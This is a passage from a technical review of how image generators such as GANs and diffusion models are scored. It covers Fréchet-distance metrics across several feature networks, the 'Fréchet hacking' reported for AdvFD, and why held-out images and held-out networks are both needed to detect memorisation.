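This model had the best average of all those they compared, 1.89, against 3.04 for the best model from another group. All the models still do worse on average than real photographs, but measured by three of the six networks, this model is already closer to the training set than real photographs are. The other three networks, especially CLIP, keep its average above 1. Adding CLIP to the loss would presumably lower the CLIP ratio too.

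Both the six-network average and human votes show that generated images still fall short of real ones. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes comparing grids of images. The new models beat the ones they started from, but even the strongest lost to validation photographs. A stress test showed that the old scores can diverge widely from image quality. With a learning rate 100 times higher, a pMF model reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and its six-network average rose to 50.66.

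GANs trained in the ordinary way have not reached an FID below the validation photographs' 1.68. Hyun and colleagues' model has an FID of 2.18. But the same loss could be applied to any GAN generator, so an FID below 1.68 in a future GAN would be weak evidence of its quality.

### Keeping the measuring network out of training

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, use the term *Fréchet hacking* for the result of optimising a fixed Fréchet distance too far. They froze a trained generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, to minimise FID alone. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56 while the images became visibly worse. In another run, they trained a generator on the Inception distance alone. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. This is overfitting in Adlam and colleagues' strict sense, except that the generator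 has overfitted to a network instead of a set of images.

Their remedy is close to a GAN. Alongside the three fixed networks, they train a fourth to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible, while the generator tries to make it small. Left alone, the fourth network could cheat by scaling up its features, because multiplying them by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features $\psi(x)$ so that those of real images always have a mean near zero and a covariance near the identity matrix:

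$$\bar\psi(x) = \big(\psi(x) - \mu_{\text{real}}\big)\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \epsilon I\big)^{-1/2}$$

Without the rescaling, the FID of one model rose to 10.69. They then scored the results on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which is part of the loss:

| Generator | FID, fixed networks only | FID, AdvFD | Held-out networks, fixed only | Held-out networks, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
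| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | | 1.00 | |

For the two JiT models, which normally need many steps per image, the improvement on held-out networks is large but barely shows up in FID. For pMF, the held-out improvement is only 6% to 7%. The gain seems to come from letting the fourth network adapt. On a smaller JiT model, the held-out average was 8.71 when that network was frozen and 6.03 when it could learn.

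The three networks are not as independent as a proper test set. The published settings, such as the weight on the new loss, are the ones that scored best on these networks, so the networks may have served partly as a validation set. ConvNeXt had also trained on ImageNet, which may be why its ratio in the previous table fell below 1 even though it was not in the loss. The fourth network is in effect a discriminator, so it could memorise training photographs. The scores would not reveal this because they all use those photographs as the reference.

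### Held-out images against held-out networks

Holding out images tests whether a generator depends on the particular photographs it trained on, while holding out a network tests whether it depends on the particular features used to train or select it. Both checks are needed, because a held-out network would miss a generator that replays the training set, and held-out images would miss one that adds the FID-lowering noise pattern to its images.

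| Check | Replays the training set | Adds the noise pattern |
|---|---|---|
| FID against held-out images | Still beats most models | Probably still looks improved |
| Fréchet distance to the training images, with a held-out network | Looks nearly perfect | Probably looks worse |
| Fréchet distance to held-out images, with a held-out network | Still beat the best models on CIFAR-10 | Probably looks worse |
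| FLD on held-out images, with a held-out network | Looks poor | Probably looks worse |

Averaging over six networks does not fix the memorisation problem, because the replaying generator would still get the best score. A random sample of 50,000 training photographs differs from the whole training set only by sampling error, while 50,000 validation photographs have the same error plus any real difference between the two sets. The replaying generator should therefore score about 1 or less on every network, whereas the best six-network average that Gao and colleagues report is 1.74.

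Using held-out images instead of training images as the reference would help in less extreme cases. When Pu and colleagues trained a generator of 3D shapes, its Fréchet distance to the training data kept falling after its distance to the test data had levelled off at about 200,000 steps, so only the test distance indicated when to stop. But a large store of real images still matches the means and covariances of held-out ones very well, whichever network computes them. FLD avoids this problem by measuring how well the samples predict each held-out image, though it tolerates some copying.

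A sensible evaluation of a GAN would report FLD or a Fréchet distance on held-out photographs, together with a count of near-duplicates. The network used for scoring should not have been trained on the same dataset, used by the GAN's developers to choose settings, or included in the discriminator. The last is a real risk now that the discriminators of Hyun and colleagues and of Li and colleagues both use pretrained vision networks. A generator trained against a network's features will tend to score well when the same network is used to evaluate it.
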